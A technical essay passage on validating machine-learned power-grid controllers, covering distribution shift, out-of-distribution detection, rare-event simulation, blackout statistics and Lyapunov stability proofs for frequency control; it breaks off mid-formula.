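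Feedback adds to the problem. Suppose a network trained to imitate an expert makes a mistake in 0.1% of decisions under familiar conditions. With one decision every five minutes, or 288 a day, it would average about 0.3 mistakes a day. Now suppose the first mistake takes the grid into a condition the expert never let arise, and every later decision that day is wrong because the training data has no example to follow. The average rises to 38 mistakes. Over T steps with a small error rate ε, the expected number of mistakes rises from εT to roughly εT²/2.

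That is the worst case, since a controller can often recover. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2025) point out in *Graph Neural Networks for Transmission Grid Topology Control* that this compounding is a known weakness of simple imitation. They suggest DAgger, a method in which the expert also supplies the right action for conditions that the network's own decisions lead to.

### Tests on changed networks

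Reinforcement learning agents can cope well with new patterns of load and generation, but losing a line is harder for them. In *Exploring grid topology reconfiguration using a simple deep reinforcement learning approach* (Subramanian, Viebahn and Tindemans, 2020), an agent trained on a single week-long scenario for a 14-bus grid ran the grid successfully in 965 of 1,000 scenarios. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) reports that an agent on a 14-bus grid survived an average of 164 out of 200 steps in normal conditions, but fewer than 50 after a forced line outage.

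Malik's full design, which splits decisions into two levels and simulates each action before allowing it, survived all 200 steps after an outage. It also ran a 118-bus grid without retraining. But the agent without the safety check survived on the larger grid too, and the tests included only a few runs, so this success is weak evidence that the check helped.

De Jong and colleagues trained networks to copy the switching decisions of slow, simulation-based experts on a 14-bus grid. The training data covered the full grid and six versions of it with one line out. They tested the networks with one of two other lines out. A fully connected network, which takes in all readings as one long list, matched the expert in 76.6% of familiar cases but only 34.7% of unfamiliar ones. A graph network's match rate fell from 78.5% to 65.1%. When they trained a graph network on the unfamiliar outages, it reached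 80.7%, so those cases were not inherently harder.

Survival fell much less. With random outages, the fully connected network completed 86.3% of simulated days with familiar outages and 83.7% with unfamiliar ones. The graph network completed about 88% in both cases. These figures understate the effect of the shift, because the unfamiliar outages were easier to survive. An agent that did nothing completed 54% of days with unfamiliar outages and 47% with familiar ones. When trained on the unfamiliar outages, the graph network completed 92.7% of the days with them.

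Survival also held up because several different switching actions can often relieve the same line, so choosing a different action from the expert's may do no harm. In frequency control after a large loss of generation, a wrong action is more likely to do harm, because a battery that responds in the wrong direction makes the shortage worse.

Classifiers of grid stability show a similar range of results. *Adaptive Spatial-Temporal Graph Learning-Enabled Short-Term Voltage Stability Assessment against Time-Varying Topological Conditions* (2026) compares several on a 319-bus model of part of a real provincial grid in South China. Each classifier uses measurements from just after a fault clears to predict whether voltages will recover within ten seconds. The unknown grid layouts in the comparison have one or two lines out of service, in combinations absent from training.

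| Classifier | Accuracy, known layouts | Accuracy, unknown layouts | Unstable cases missed, unknown layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 86.0% | 78.2% | 20.7% |
| Convolutional network | 93.0% | 85.1% | 14.1% |
| Graph network given the grid's connections | 96.6% | 93.3% | 7.1% |
| Graph network that infers connections from measurements | 99.1% | 97.5% | 2.0% |

The last classifier transferred well, but half of its test cases were unstable, while real instability is rare. Its published scores correspond to false alarms in about 3% of stable cases. If one fault in 1,000 led to instability, the classifier would give about 31 false alarms for every true one, which would be a serious problem if each alarm disconnected customers.

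Pretraining on varied data also seems to help. *Universal Transient Stability Analysis* (2025) tests models that predict how a grid responds to a fault. When two or three elements failed together, which the models had not been trained on, the squared errors of two older networks rose about 13-fold and 30-fold. A pretrained transformer (the type of network behind language models) had almost the same error on unstable cases as with single failures.

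Larger grids can make transfer look easier, but an average over thousands of buses can hide a severe local error. *Transferable Graph Learning for Transmission Congestion Management via Busbar Splitting* (2025) finds that models trained on an intact grid lose less accuracy after an outage when the grid is large, because one line matters less. *A unified power-grid representation for reuse across network structures and computational tasks* (2026) describes a model that calculates voltages and their angles on a 25,000-bus grid. Opening one line left the average angle error at 0.0038 degrees but raised the largest error from 0.072 to 28.4 degrees.

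That largest error came from one of 56 test cases, in which the outage left a few buses only weakly connected to the rest of the grid. The April 2026 near miss in the eastern United States also occurred where the connection was weak. A model's average error may therefore be the least reliable guide to its accuracy at the buses where inverters are most likely to become unstable.

The same researchers trained a network to correct voltages on 321 examples from three grids. The network could test its proposals in a simulator and retry several times. With all lines in service, it succeeded in 77% to 100% of cases on those three grids and 60% to 75% on five others. Their stability classifier was only 67.8% accurate on a grid for which it had no labelled examples, but it identified every unstable case, so all its errors were false alarms.

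### Tests at changed inertia

A controller that works at one inertia level can cause instability at another. Suppose that a battery fleet alone controls frequency on a small grid. It raises its output by K for each hertz that frequency falls, after a delay of τ seconds. With stored energy E and normal frequency f0, the resulting oscillations die away only if

K × f0 × τ / (2E) < π/2 ≈ 1.57

On a 50 Hz grid with 4 GW·s of stored energy, a controller that responds with 400 MW per hertz after a half-second delay is stable, with a loop gain times delay of 1.25. If stored energy falls to 2 GW·s, that product rises to 2.5, and each frequency swing is larger than the one before. The instability doesn't show in the controller's readings beforehand, because frequency stays near 50 Hz until something disturbs it.

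One remedy is to design a controller for several inertia levels at once. Srivastava, Hidalgo-Gonzalez and Cortés (2022), in *Learning Invariant Stabilizing Controllers for Frequency Regulation under Variable Inertia*, fitted a single linear controller to the best responses at several levels. They required it to keep the modelled grid stable at all of these levels, even when inertia switches between them, but the guarantee covers only those levels.

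*Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (Shamseldein, 2026) reports the most direct test of a neural network at several inertia levels. A transformer learned from simulated records of a conventional controller, then set the output of 48 generators on a 140-bus model of the grid in northeastern North America. A safety check screened each proposed action, and the conventional controller took over if the action was rejected. The table gives inertia in seconds (stored energy divided by the generators' total rated capacity).

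| Inertia (seconds) | Share of actions rejected |
|---|---|
| 5.2 | 99.9% |
| 4.1 | 99.9% |
| 3.1 (training level) | 1.6% |
| 2.1 | 11.5% |

The check rejected almost everything at the two higher inertia levels, even though more inertia normally makes frequency easier to control. Shamseldein attributes this to the network having specialised in the grid it was trained on. If so, engineers cannot assume that a controller that works at low inertia is also safe at high inertia.

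The evidence has weaknesses, though. Shamseldein also writes that inertia varied between 3 and 8 seconds in the training data, so both higher inertia levels would fall within the training range. A network retrained on the full data in a separate run had 14% of its actions rejected, compared with 0.8% for the main network, so rejection rates depend partly on chance in training. The simulator also rebalanced power at every step, which kept frequency close to 60 Hz whatever the controller did.

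Earlier studies were more encouraging but tested less. In *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Fast Frequency Control in Low-Inertia Power Systems* (2020), an agent adapted after inertia at two generators fell by 30%, but only through further training. In *Optimal Inter-area Oscillation Damping Control* (2023), Liang, Huo and colleagues trained a controller on a linearised model of a 39-bus grid, in which every response is proportional to its cause. The controller also succeeded in damping oscillations in the full nonlinear model, although both models describe the same grid.

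### When many units run the same policy

The shared design errors that Bell warns about can make large losses much more frequent. For example, if a grid has 100 batteries of 10 MW each, and each battery responds wrongly in 1% of disturbances, the average loss is 10 MW per disturbance whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, the grid loses more than 50 MW only about once in 1,900 disturbances. If all the batteries run the same policy on the same input, they fail together, and the grid loses the full 1,000 MW once in 100 disturbances.

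Real batteries measure conditions at their own sites, so their inputs differ somewhat. But frequency is nearly the same everywhere, so frequency controllers are more likely to fail together than voltage controllers.

Copies of a controller can also cause problems when each one works as designed. In the stability condition above, K is the response of the whole fleet. Forty batteries that each deliver 10 MW per hertz give the stable value of 1.25. Eighty give 2.5, the same value as if inertia had halved. If a developer trained the policy with 40 units in the simulator, selling more batteries would create a distribution shift.

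Training each network from a different random start may not provide enough variety. When de Jong and colleagues trained five fully connected networks this way, all had an accuracy of about 35% on the unfamiliar outages. Switching to a graph network helped far more. But different designs trained in the same simulator still can't learn from anything it leaves out.

### Detecting unfamiliar conditions

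Premise 4 of the assurance argument is that monitoring detects any departure from the operating envelope. Three common kinds of detector look for inputs unlike the training data.

A distance-based detector measures how far a set of readings x lies from the training average μ. A standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance d, where

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The matrix Σ records how much each reading varies in the training data and how the readings vary together. The detector raises an alarm when d exceeds a threshold. Because the detector accounts for correlations, it can detect an unusual combination of readings even when each reading is ordinary on its own.

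An ensemble detector compares the outputs of several networks trained on the same task and raises an alarm when they disagree. This works if the networks disagree mainly where training data is sparse. If they all learned the same wrong rule from the same simulator, they will agree and the detector will not raise an alarm.

Conformal methods set the threshold for any such score. The developer calculates the score for n examples kept out of training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and chooses an acceptable false alarm rate α. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With 999 examples and α = 1%, it is the 990th lowest score. If a new example comes from the same distribution, the chance that its score exceeds the threshold is at most 1%.

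This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar conditions but does not establish what share of unfamiliar conditions the detector will catch. The study of conformal certificates for frequency control therefore treated its one unfamiliar line trip as outside the guarantee.

Even the false alarm rate is hard to make low enough. A controller that acts ten times a second makes 864,000 decisions a day, so a 1% rate could mean 8,640 false alarms a day. Reducing this to about one a day requires a rate near one in a million, and the rule then needs about a million calibration examples. Ten readings a second would supply that many in 28 hours, but successive readings are too alike to count as separate examples.

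### Ordinary readings before the Iberian collapse

Just before voltages in Spain began to climb, readings on the 400 kV network were within the normal range and lines were carrying less power than earlier. A detector that has learned to associate lightly loaded lines with higher voltage may not flag this combination as unusual.

Invented figures show why. Suppose that voltage is 1.5 standard deviations above average, line flow is 1.5 below, and the two have a correlation of −0.9 in the training data. For two such readings, a and b, measured in standard deviations and with correlation ρ, the Mahalanobis formula becomes

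d² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

The distance is 1.5, so the detector raises no alarm. If flow were 1.5 above average at the same high voltage, the distance would be 6.7, far above any usual threshold. But the operator might only have installed new equipment to support voltage on busy lines. In that case, the detector would stop a controller that was in no danger, while missing the conditions that came before a blackout.

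More inputs would have helped somewhat. A detector tracking recent frequency and voltage might well have reacted to the first oscillation at 12:03, and one that counted the plants controlling voltage in the south could have detected how few there were. But the first relay to trip acted on a voltage that the 400 kV readings did not include. The members of an ensemble trained in a simulator where every plant stays connected up to 435 kV would all have classified 418 kV as safe.

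Tests on simulated data point to the same limits. In the South China study, measurements from different network layouts overlapped, so the readings were not always enough to identify the grid's layout. De Jong and colleagues also found many errors in cases close to known examples. A graph network was 93% accurate when the most similar example had the same correct action, but only 44% accurate when that example's correct action was different. Similarity to known examples is therefore weak evidence that an action is correct.

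During the Blue Cut fire, inverters disconnected because of false frequency readings, although the grid's actual frequency was normal. A detector that switched off every controller with unusual readings could cause a similar loss of generation, so the response to an alarm needs to be safe even when the alarm is false.

Checking predictions against measurements can reveal some changes that checking inputs misses. If a 50 Hz grid with 200 GW·s of stored energy loses a 200 MW generator, frequency should initially fall at 0.025 Hz per second. A fall of 0.05 Hz per second would suggest that the grid has only half the expected inertia, even if every reading beforehand was normal. Small disturbances happen often enough for operators to make these checks routinely. The checks can also reveal some changes in inverter software, but not a limit that takes effect only after several deep voltage dips,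 like the one in South Australia's wind turbines.

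## How much testing can show about rare events

Monitoring may miss unfamiliar conditions, so an engineer can look for evidence in the controller's record instead. A record without failures is stronger evidence when the controller has had many chances to fail. Rare disturbances provide few such chances, so the record may show only that the controller has not yet faced one.

### The rule of three

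Suppose a controller fails in a share p of qualifying disturbances, meaning those severe enough to need it, and that these are independent of one another. The chance that it comes through n of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so taking logarithms of both sides gives

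p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. The table applies it to a grid with two qualifying disturbances a year.

| Years without a failure | Clean events | 95% upper bound on failures per event |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 14% |
| 50 | 100 | 3% |
| 150 | 300 | 1% |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 150 years, and a single failure during that time would extend it to about 235. Even 1% is not a demanding target, since it allows one failure every 50 years on average.

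Real disturbances are rarely independent. One storm can cause five disturbances in an afternoon, with the same lines out and the same plants running. If the controller would either handle all five or fail in all five, they count as one test, so 300 disturbances in groups of five count as only 60 tests. If the controller handles them all, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 5%.

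The grid also changes over 150 years, as Britain's falling inertia floor shows. Retraining the controller restarts the count of events, because the old record belongs to a different policy. Ten similar grids could pool their records and reach 300 events in 15 years, but only if their relays, inverters and inertia are alike enough for a success on one to count as evidence for the others.

A controller with a clean record can also have a specific weakness. Suppose it always fails in one type of disturbance, which makes up 0.5% of the qualifying ones. It would still have a 22% chance of getting through 300 events without a failure. The rule of three would be correct in that case, because the failure rate is below 1%, but a failure in that type of disturbance might black out the country.

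### Blackout sizes and what they do to averages

A failure rate counts every failure equally, although blackouts differ enormously in size. Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020), in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids*, analysed US government records of blackouts from 2002 to 2018. Above about 140,000 customers, the chance that a blackout affects more than x customers follows a power law:

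P(S > x) ≈ C × x^(−α)

The estimated α is 1.31 ± 0.08. Under this law, a blackout ten times as large is about 20 times as rare. This heavy-tailed distribution gives a blackout at least ten times the average size a chance of about 1 in 135, compared with 1 in 22,000 under an exponential distribution with the same average. The largest 1% of these blackouts, only four or five of the 448 in the fitted range, would account for about a third of all customers affected.

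The variance of a power law is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is also infinite when α is 1 or less. Real blackouts have a maximum size, so the true values are finite, but an average over past events is still very unreliable. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, found α between 0.73 and 1.47 for outage costs at five US utilities. They assumed that the worst possible event was a month-long total blackout. One utility had 572 large events in six years, and under that assumption the standard error of the average cost per event was still 144% of the average.

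*Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026), a later study of customer minutes lost, calculates how many large events each utility would need to bring the standard error of a plain total down to 10%. The same utility would need about 160,000 events, or 1,200 years of records. Averaging the logarithms of event sizes instead would take 200 events, or a year and a half of records. This average is a stable way to track whether large events are getting worse, but it doesn't give the expected loss.

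The evidence for a power law is good but incomplete. *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems* (2023) lists similar tails in data from Europe, China, New Zealand and Norway. But in *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009), the law fits only the largest 15% of events by energy not supplied. The tail also depends on how event size is measured. *Measuring outage resilience in a distribution system with the number of outages* (2026) reports that at one US utility, α is 1.3 for the number of outages in an event but 0.83 for customer minutes lost.

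Researchers also disagree about what causes the heavy tail. Earlier work suggested that grids drift towards their capacity limits, where failures of every size occur. Nesti and colleagues argue that the tail of blackout sizes comes from the tail of city sizes, for which they find an α of 1.37. If they are right, stronger networks would lower C but leave α unchanged, and better controllers would presumably do the same. On either account, a trial that compares average losses is weak evidence for a learned controller unless it includes some of the largest events.

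### Simulating failures that seldom happen

A simulator can supply more disturbances in a night than a grid does in a century. The simplest method is plain random sampling: draw the grid's condition and the disturbance at random, run the simulation, and count the failures. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, show that estimating a failure probability p with relative error δ takes about

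N = 1 / (p × δ²)

runs. For a failure with a probability of one in 100,000 and an error of 10%, that is 10 million runs. Showing only that the probability is below one in 100,000 takes far fewer, because by the rule of three 300,000 clean runs are enough.

#### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws dangerous conditions more often than they really occur, then corrects for having done so. If p(x) is the real probability density of scenario x and q(x) is the density from which the engineer draws, the estimate is

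(1/N) × Σ I(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where I is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. A scenario that the engineer draws 5,000 times too often counts for one 5,000th of a failure.

Suppose a controller fails only when very low inertia coincides with a very large loss, that this combination arises in one of every 10,000 runs drawn from the ordinary distribution, and that the controller fails in 10% of such cases. The failure probability is then one in 100,000. If half the runs are instead drawn from this dangerous region and half from the ordinary distribution, about 5% of all runs fail. Estimating the failure probability with a 10% error then takes about 1,900 runs, compared with 10 million if all runs come from the ordinary distribution.

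Suppose a second, equally likely kind of failure lies outside the region and nobody suspected it. The 950 ordinary runs have only about a 1% chance of including it. The estimate will almost certainly be half the true value, and its calculated error will still be about 10%.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper bound that allows for failures like this one. In their test on a car's cruise control, it converged on the true failure probability faster than a bound from plain sampling. After 1,900 runs in the grid example, however, their formula gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.9%, some 900 times the estimate. Importance sampling can measure a known kind of failure with relatively few runs, but ruling out unknown kinds still takes many ordinary runs.

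Importance sampling works best when a formula describes the failures. Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, estimated the chance that voltage angles on a grid exceed any of 5,772 limits. With 10,000 samples, they estimated probabilities below 10⁻²² to within about 0.24%. Their model used a normal distribution and explicit limits, but nobody has a formula for the conditions in which a neural network fails. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, also report that existing versions of the method do not scale to systems that make long sequences of decisions.

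#### Splitting and subset simulation

Another approach reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. Suppose failure means a frequency below 48.8 Hz. The engineer runs 1,000 random scenarios and keeps the 100 with the lowest frequency. Small random changes to these produce 900 more scenarios that are at least as bad as the mildest of the 100. The engineer keeps the worst tenth of the new set and repeats the process until runs fall below 48.8 Hz. Each step has a probability of 0.1, so five steps reach an event with a probability of 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

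This method is called subset simulation. In a closely related method, splitting, the engineer copies each bad run when it crosses the threshold and continues each copy with different random events. This avoids recomputing the first part of the run, but something random has to happen after the split, such as a further fault or a variation in relay timing. Every copy also keeps the original run's fixed parameters, including inertia.

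According to Beck and Zuev's formula, subset simulation needs roughly 83,000 runs to estimate a probability of one in 100,000 with a 10% error, about 120 times fewer than plain sampling. For a probability of one in a million, it needs about 800 times fewer.

Liu, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events*, tested a method for sampling rare failures on a nine-bus grid with two wind farms, where a short circuit made generators lose synchronism in about one in 2,000 scenarios. With 3,700 runs, its error was 33%, compared with 69% for plain sampling. Plain sampling found no failures in 22 of 100 attempts. The method also showed that low demand at one bus was the main contributor to instability, which a study of peak load alone would have missed.

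Both methods need a measure of how close each run came to failure. Frequency and rotor angle provide one if the grid deteriorates gradually. If failure depends on a relay that trips at a sharp threshold, milder runs may show no sign of how close they came to tripping it, which leaves nothing to guide the search.

#### Searching for failures

An engineer who wants to repair a controller may care more about finding failures than about estimating their probability. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) fit a fast statistical model to the simulation runs so far, use it to predict which conditions cause failures, simulate those conditions, and refit the model. For grids, *Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes methods that search for the most probable path to a blackout. A failure found this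 way shows that the simulated controller can fail, but a search that finds none proves little, because such searches usually cover a limited part of the failure space, as Dietrich and colleagues note.

### A whole grid under random conditions

Sabot, Labeau and Henneaux (2025), in *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems*, applied these ideas to a standard 73-bus test grid with a large share of wind and solar power. They simulated 708 contingencies, all line faults in which protection partly failed. The line disconnected late in 114 of these, and a stuck circuit breaker took out a second line in the other 594. For each contingency, they drew operating conditions at random from a database built from weather data and a market model.

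They stopped sampling a contingency once the error in its estimated risk was small enough. Their bound on that error is

f × √(σ²/N + 3β²/N²)

where f is how often the contingency occurs, σ² is the variance of its cost in the N runs so far, and β is the gap between the average cost so far and the cost of a complete blackout. The first term is ordinary sampling error. The second comes from the rule of three and covers a blackout that all N runs may have missed. Without it, a contingency that caused no harm in its first few runs would appear to have zero risk and zero error.

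Plain sampling was the better choice for most contingencies, because the second term was larger and importance sampling reduces only the first. The same argument applies to using a learned model to skip simulations, because a model trained on the first batch will not account for dangers absent from that batch.

The study ran about 157,000 simulations using about 400 core-hours, which would cost around €120 to rent. Only about 3% of scenarios caused any loss of supply, and ten contingencies accounted for more than 40% of the total risk. The standard error was under 5% for the total risk but above 50% for the risk from every contingency outside those ten. In about a fifth of the harmful scenarios, small differences in relay timing could change the order of events, and in half of those scenarios they also changed the final damage. A single run of such a scenario is therefore not a reliable test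 of a controller.

Sabot and colleagues estimate that the runs for a grid the size of France's would take about 60,000 core-hours. Their study did not include a learned controller. Engineers could add one, but they would have to repeat the runs whenever they retrained it.

The probabilities used in such a study are uncertain. One French source gives 2.5 line faults per 100 km a year, while a Finnish one gives 0.27 for 400 kV lines. The estimated risk is proportional to the fault rate, so choosing the wrong figure could make the estimate too high or too low by a factor of about nine, and running more simulations would not correct the error.

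### Sampling near the security boundary

Most random scenarios are clearly safe or clearly unsafe, so they don't help much in locating the boundary between the two. Giraud, Charles and colleagues (2025), in *A Dataset Generation Toolbox for Dynamic Security Assessment*, concentrate on scenarios near that boundary, which they set at a damping ratio of 3%. Their method first rules out large regions where no workable operating condition exists. It then starts from the remaining points and adjusts generator outputs to move towards the boundary, taking smaller steps as it gets closer.

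Of the resulting samples, 85% on the 39-bus grid and 79% on the 162-bus grid had damping ratios within a quarter of a percentage point of the limit. The researchers then trained decision trees to tell secure conditions from insecure ones. The scores below reflect both missed and false classifications, and a perfect score is 1.

| Training samples | 39 buses, cases near the limit | 162 buses, cases near the limit |
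|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Importance sampling | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Walks towards the limit | 0.77 | 0.72 |

The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because that method also generated the test cases near the limit. But its trees also scored 0.95 and 0.99 on evenly spread cases, so concentrating on the limit did not make them perform poorly elsewhere. On the larger grid, the method still missed part of the boundary. The study covers only small disturbances on grids without renewable plants, not short circuits or the loss of a generator.

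### When the simulator is wrong

All of this tests premise 3 of the assurance argument, that the controller keeps the modelled grid within its limits. Premise 2, that the model is right, needs separate evidence. The two combine as

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(real failure that the simulator shows as safe)

More runs reduce uncertainty about the first term only. Ten million runs without a failure bring that term below about 3 in 10 million, but if there is a 1% chance that the second term applies in a given disturbance, the total bound is still about 1%. Importance sampling, splitting and adaptive search choose which scenarios to simulate but don't change the simulator's result for a given scenario, so they can't find a failure that the simulator cannot produce.

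#### Phasors and waveforms

Electromagnetic transient simulations follow the actual waveform, so they can reproduce brief voltage spikes and distorted waves like those that caused the false frequency readings during the Blue Cut fire. They usually need time steps of tens of microseconds or less, while phasor simulations, which treat each voltage as a clean wave, typically use steps of a few milliseconds.

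Cutting the time step from 5 milliseconds to 50 microseconds increases computing time because it multiplies the number of steps by 100. At about nine seconds per run, as in Sabot and colleagues' study, 10 million phasor runs would take 25,000 core-hours and cost about €7,500. With 100 times as many steps, the same number of runs would cost about €750,000 for one version of one controller, and detailed inverter models would add to that.

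A practical compromise is to run many cases in a phasor simulation and repeat the worst ones in a full waveform simulation. This misses any case that the phasor simulation wrongly shows as safe. Engineers can check for such cases by also repeating a random sample of the apparently safe ones. If all 300 cases in a sample stay safe, the rule of three implies, with 95% confidence, that less than about 1% of the apparently safe cases are unsafe in the waveform simulation. But a waveform simulation is only as accurate as its control and protection settings, and manufacturers often supply inverter models that users cannot inspect.

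#### Unrecorded settings and hidden solar power

If a simulator keeps every plant connected up to 435 kV, no sampling method will find a cascade like Spain's. Engineers who know that a relay exists but not its setting can treat the threshold as random, so that the simulator can produce the failure. Sabot and colleagues vary relay timing and measurement accuracy in this way, but only slightly and around known settings. They leave out relays that trip when they should not, because good models are lacking. They note, however, that such hidden failures aggravated most past blackouts.

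Rooftop solar causes a different problem, because the operator usually measures only net load. A district that draws 50 MW from the grid may be using 50 MW with no solar output, or 80 MW with 30 MW supplied by rooftop panels. If high voltage trips the panels, net load stays at 50 MW in the first case and jumps to 80 MW in the second. Engineers can again simulate a range of possibilities, provided they have some idea how much solar power is there and when it disconnects.

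### From the laboratory to the live grid

Tests with real equipment can expose some errors that simulation alone misses. In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the actual controller to a simulated grid that runs in real time. The controller receives signals as it would in service, and its commands feed back into the simulation. A more elaborate version connects a real inverter to the simulated grid through power amplifiers.

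Such a test includes the device's actual delays, measurement filters and built-in protection, which can determine whether a controller is stable. The battery fleet in the earlier example, with 4 GW·s of stored energy and a half-second delay, becomes unstable if the delay exceeds 0.63 seconds. An extra 0.13 seconds in a communications link would be enough, and a simulation that assumed the designer's figure would miss the instability. But these tests are slow because they run in real time. A ten-hour night allows 1,200 tests of 30 seconds each, which can bring the upper bound down to 0.25% at best. The tests also still rely on a model of the grid around the device.

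In shadow operation, the controller receives live measurements and calculates actions, but nothing carries them out. This exposes it to real noise, missing data and unusual network layouts, and shows how often its monitoring raises false alarms. Engineers can compare its calculated actions with those of the existing controls, but they cannot observe how those actions would have affected the grid, so shadow operation doesn't test whether one mistake would lead to others. It is also limited to the same two qualifying disturbances a year.

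A staged trial lets the controller operate a small amount of real equipment, then adds more in steps. If it controls 10 MW of batteries and discharges them when it should charge them, the error is at most 20 MW, which a large grid can absorb. The operator can also create disturbances deliberately, such as by disconnecting a generator at an agreed time. One such test a month would raise the number of events from 2 to 14 a year and cut the time needed to observe 300 of them from 150 years to about 21. However, no operator would deliberately cause the severe combinations of disturbances that matter most.

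Small trials also cannot show how a large number of copies of a controller will behave together, since a fleet that is stable at one size may be unstable at twice that size. Each increase in the fleet needs its own trial, long enough to include a disturbance. If there are two qualifying disturbances a year on average, a ten-week trial, the minimum for Britain's lower inertia floor, has a 68% chance of including none.

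## Controllers designed so that a stability proof applies

A mathematical proof can cover a whole class of disturbances, while tests only sample them. One way to make such a proof possible for a learned controller is to restrict the form of its neural network so that every allowed setting of the coefficients keeps the modelled grid stable. Training then selects the setting that performs best. Because the guarantee does not depend on the training data, it extends to disturbances that never appeared in training, provided that the grid behaves like the model.

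A more common approach is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the simulated grid goes outside its limits. This discourages instability in the training runs but does not guarantee stability in other runs.

### A quantity that can only decrease

These proofs use a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity whose steady decrease proves that a system returns to equilibrium. A simple example is a block of mass m that slides on a table and is tied to a wall by a spring. Let x be its distance from the rest position and v its speed. The spring pulls it back with force k × x, and drag resists its motion with force c × v. Its energy is

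V = ½ m v² + ½ k x²

The kinetic part changes at the rate v × (−k x − c v), and the spring part at the rate k x × v. The spring terms cancel, which leaves

dV/dt = −c v²

Energy falls whenever the block moves, and the block can stay still only at the rest position, because the spring pulls it everywhere else. The block therefore always ends up there, and we can prove this without calculating its path.

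If a motor replaces the drag and pushes back with force u(v), energy changes at the rate −v × u(v). Any rule that always pushes against the motion drains energy, whether it is a linear function or a neural network.

### The proof for frequency control

Cui, Jiang and Zhang (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control*, applied this idea to batteries and other inverter-based resources. They used the swing equation at each bus i, instead of treating the grid as one rotating mass:

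dθ_i/dt = ω_i

M_i × dω_i/dt = p_i − D_i ω_i − u_i(ω_i) − Σ_j B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j)

Here θ_i is the angle of the voltage wave at bus i, ω_i is the deviation of the bus's frequency from normal, M_i is its inertia, and p_i is its generation minus its load. D_i measures how strongly local load and generators resist a change in frequency, and B_ij measures how strongly the line between buses i and j ties them together. The controller measures only ω_i at its own bus and takes power u_i(ω_i) out of the grid. A negative u_i means the battery discharges.

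The energy function again has a kinetic part and a part that behaves like a spring:

V = ½ Σ M_i ω_i² + W(θ)

W(θ) = −½ Σ_i Σ_j B_ij [cos(θ_i − θ_j) − cos(θ*_i − θ*_j)] − Σ_i p_i (θ_i − θ*_i)

The angles θ* are those at which the grid is in balance. Suppose first that total generation matches total load, so that frequency returns to normal. The kinetic part changes at the rate

Σ ω_i × [p_i − D_i ω_i − u_i(ω_i) − Σ_j B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j)]

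and W changes at the rate

Σ ω_i × [Σ_j B_ij sin(θ_i − θ_j) − p_i]

When the two are added, the line flows and the p_i terms cancel:

dV/dt = −Σ D_i ω_i² − Σ ω_i u_i(ω_i)

The first sum always drains energy. The second also does if u_i has the same sign as ω_i, meaning the battery charges when frequency is high and discharges when it is low. Cui and colleagues add a small third term to V, which lets them prove that deviations shrink exponentially.

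#### Why the response must keep increasing

After a power station trips, generation no longer matches load, and frequency settles at some deviation ω* below normal. The energy function then has to measure deviations from ω*, and its rate of change becomes

dV/dt = −Σ D_i (ω_i − ω*)² − Σ (ω_i − ω*) × [u_i(ω_i) − u_i(ω*)]

Having the right sign is no longer enough. For example, a battery might discharge 100 MW when frequency is 0.1 Hz low, 80 MW at 0.2 Hz and 60 MW at 0.3 Hz. Its response always has the right sign, but if the grid settles at 0.2 Hz below normal and then dips another 0.1 Hz, the battery delivers 20 MW less and deepens the dip.

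The value of ω* depends on how much generation the grid loses, which nobody knows in advance. To drain energy for every possible ω*, the response u_i has to pass through zero and never decrease as ω_i rises. The D_i terms could make up for a small decrease, but relying on them would require knowing their size.

This condition does not depend on inertia, damping or the grid's layout. Within the model, the grid therefore stays stable if inertia falls, the lines change or the number of batteries doubles, any of which can cause an ordinary trained neural network to fail.

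#### What the proof leaves open

A battery that does nothing also meets the condition, since a response of zero never decreases. The theorem shows that the controller does not destabilise the modelled grid, but it does not limit how far frequency falls before settling. It therefore supports only part of the assurance argument's third premise, that the grid stays within its limits.

The guarantee also depends on the size of the disturbance. The energy argument supports it only for starting states with too little energy to push the angle difference between directly connected buses to 90 degrees. Cui and colleagues state that it covers all starting frequencies as long as these differences are below 90 degrees. This is too generous, because a machine that is already turning fast enough will swing past 90 degrees before anything can slow it.

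If a short circuit stops a machine with inertia M from exporting power P for t seconds, the machine's speed rises by P t / M and it gains energy (P t)² / (2M). Halving the inertia doubles the energy added by the same fault, so the guarantee covers fewer faults.

### Building the restriction into the network

Cui and colleagues build the response from units that output max(x, 0), a standard component of neural networks. For frequencies above normal, the response is

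f(ω) = q_1 max(ω, 0) + q_2 max(ω − c_2, 0) + q_3 max(ω − c_3, 0) + …

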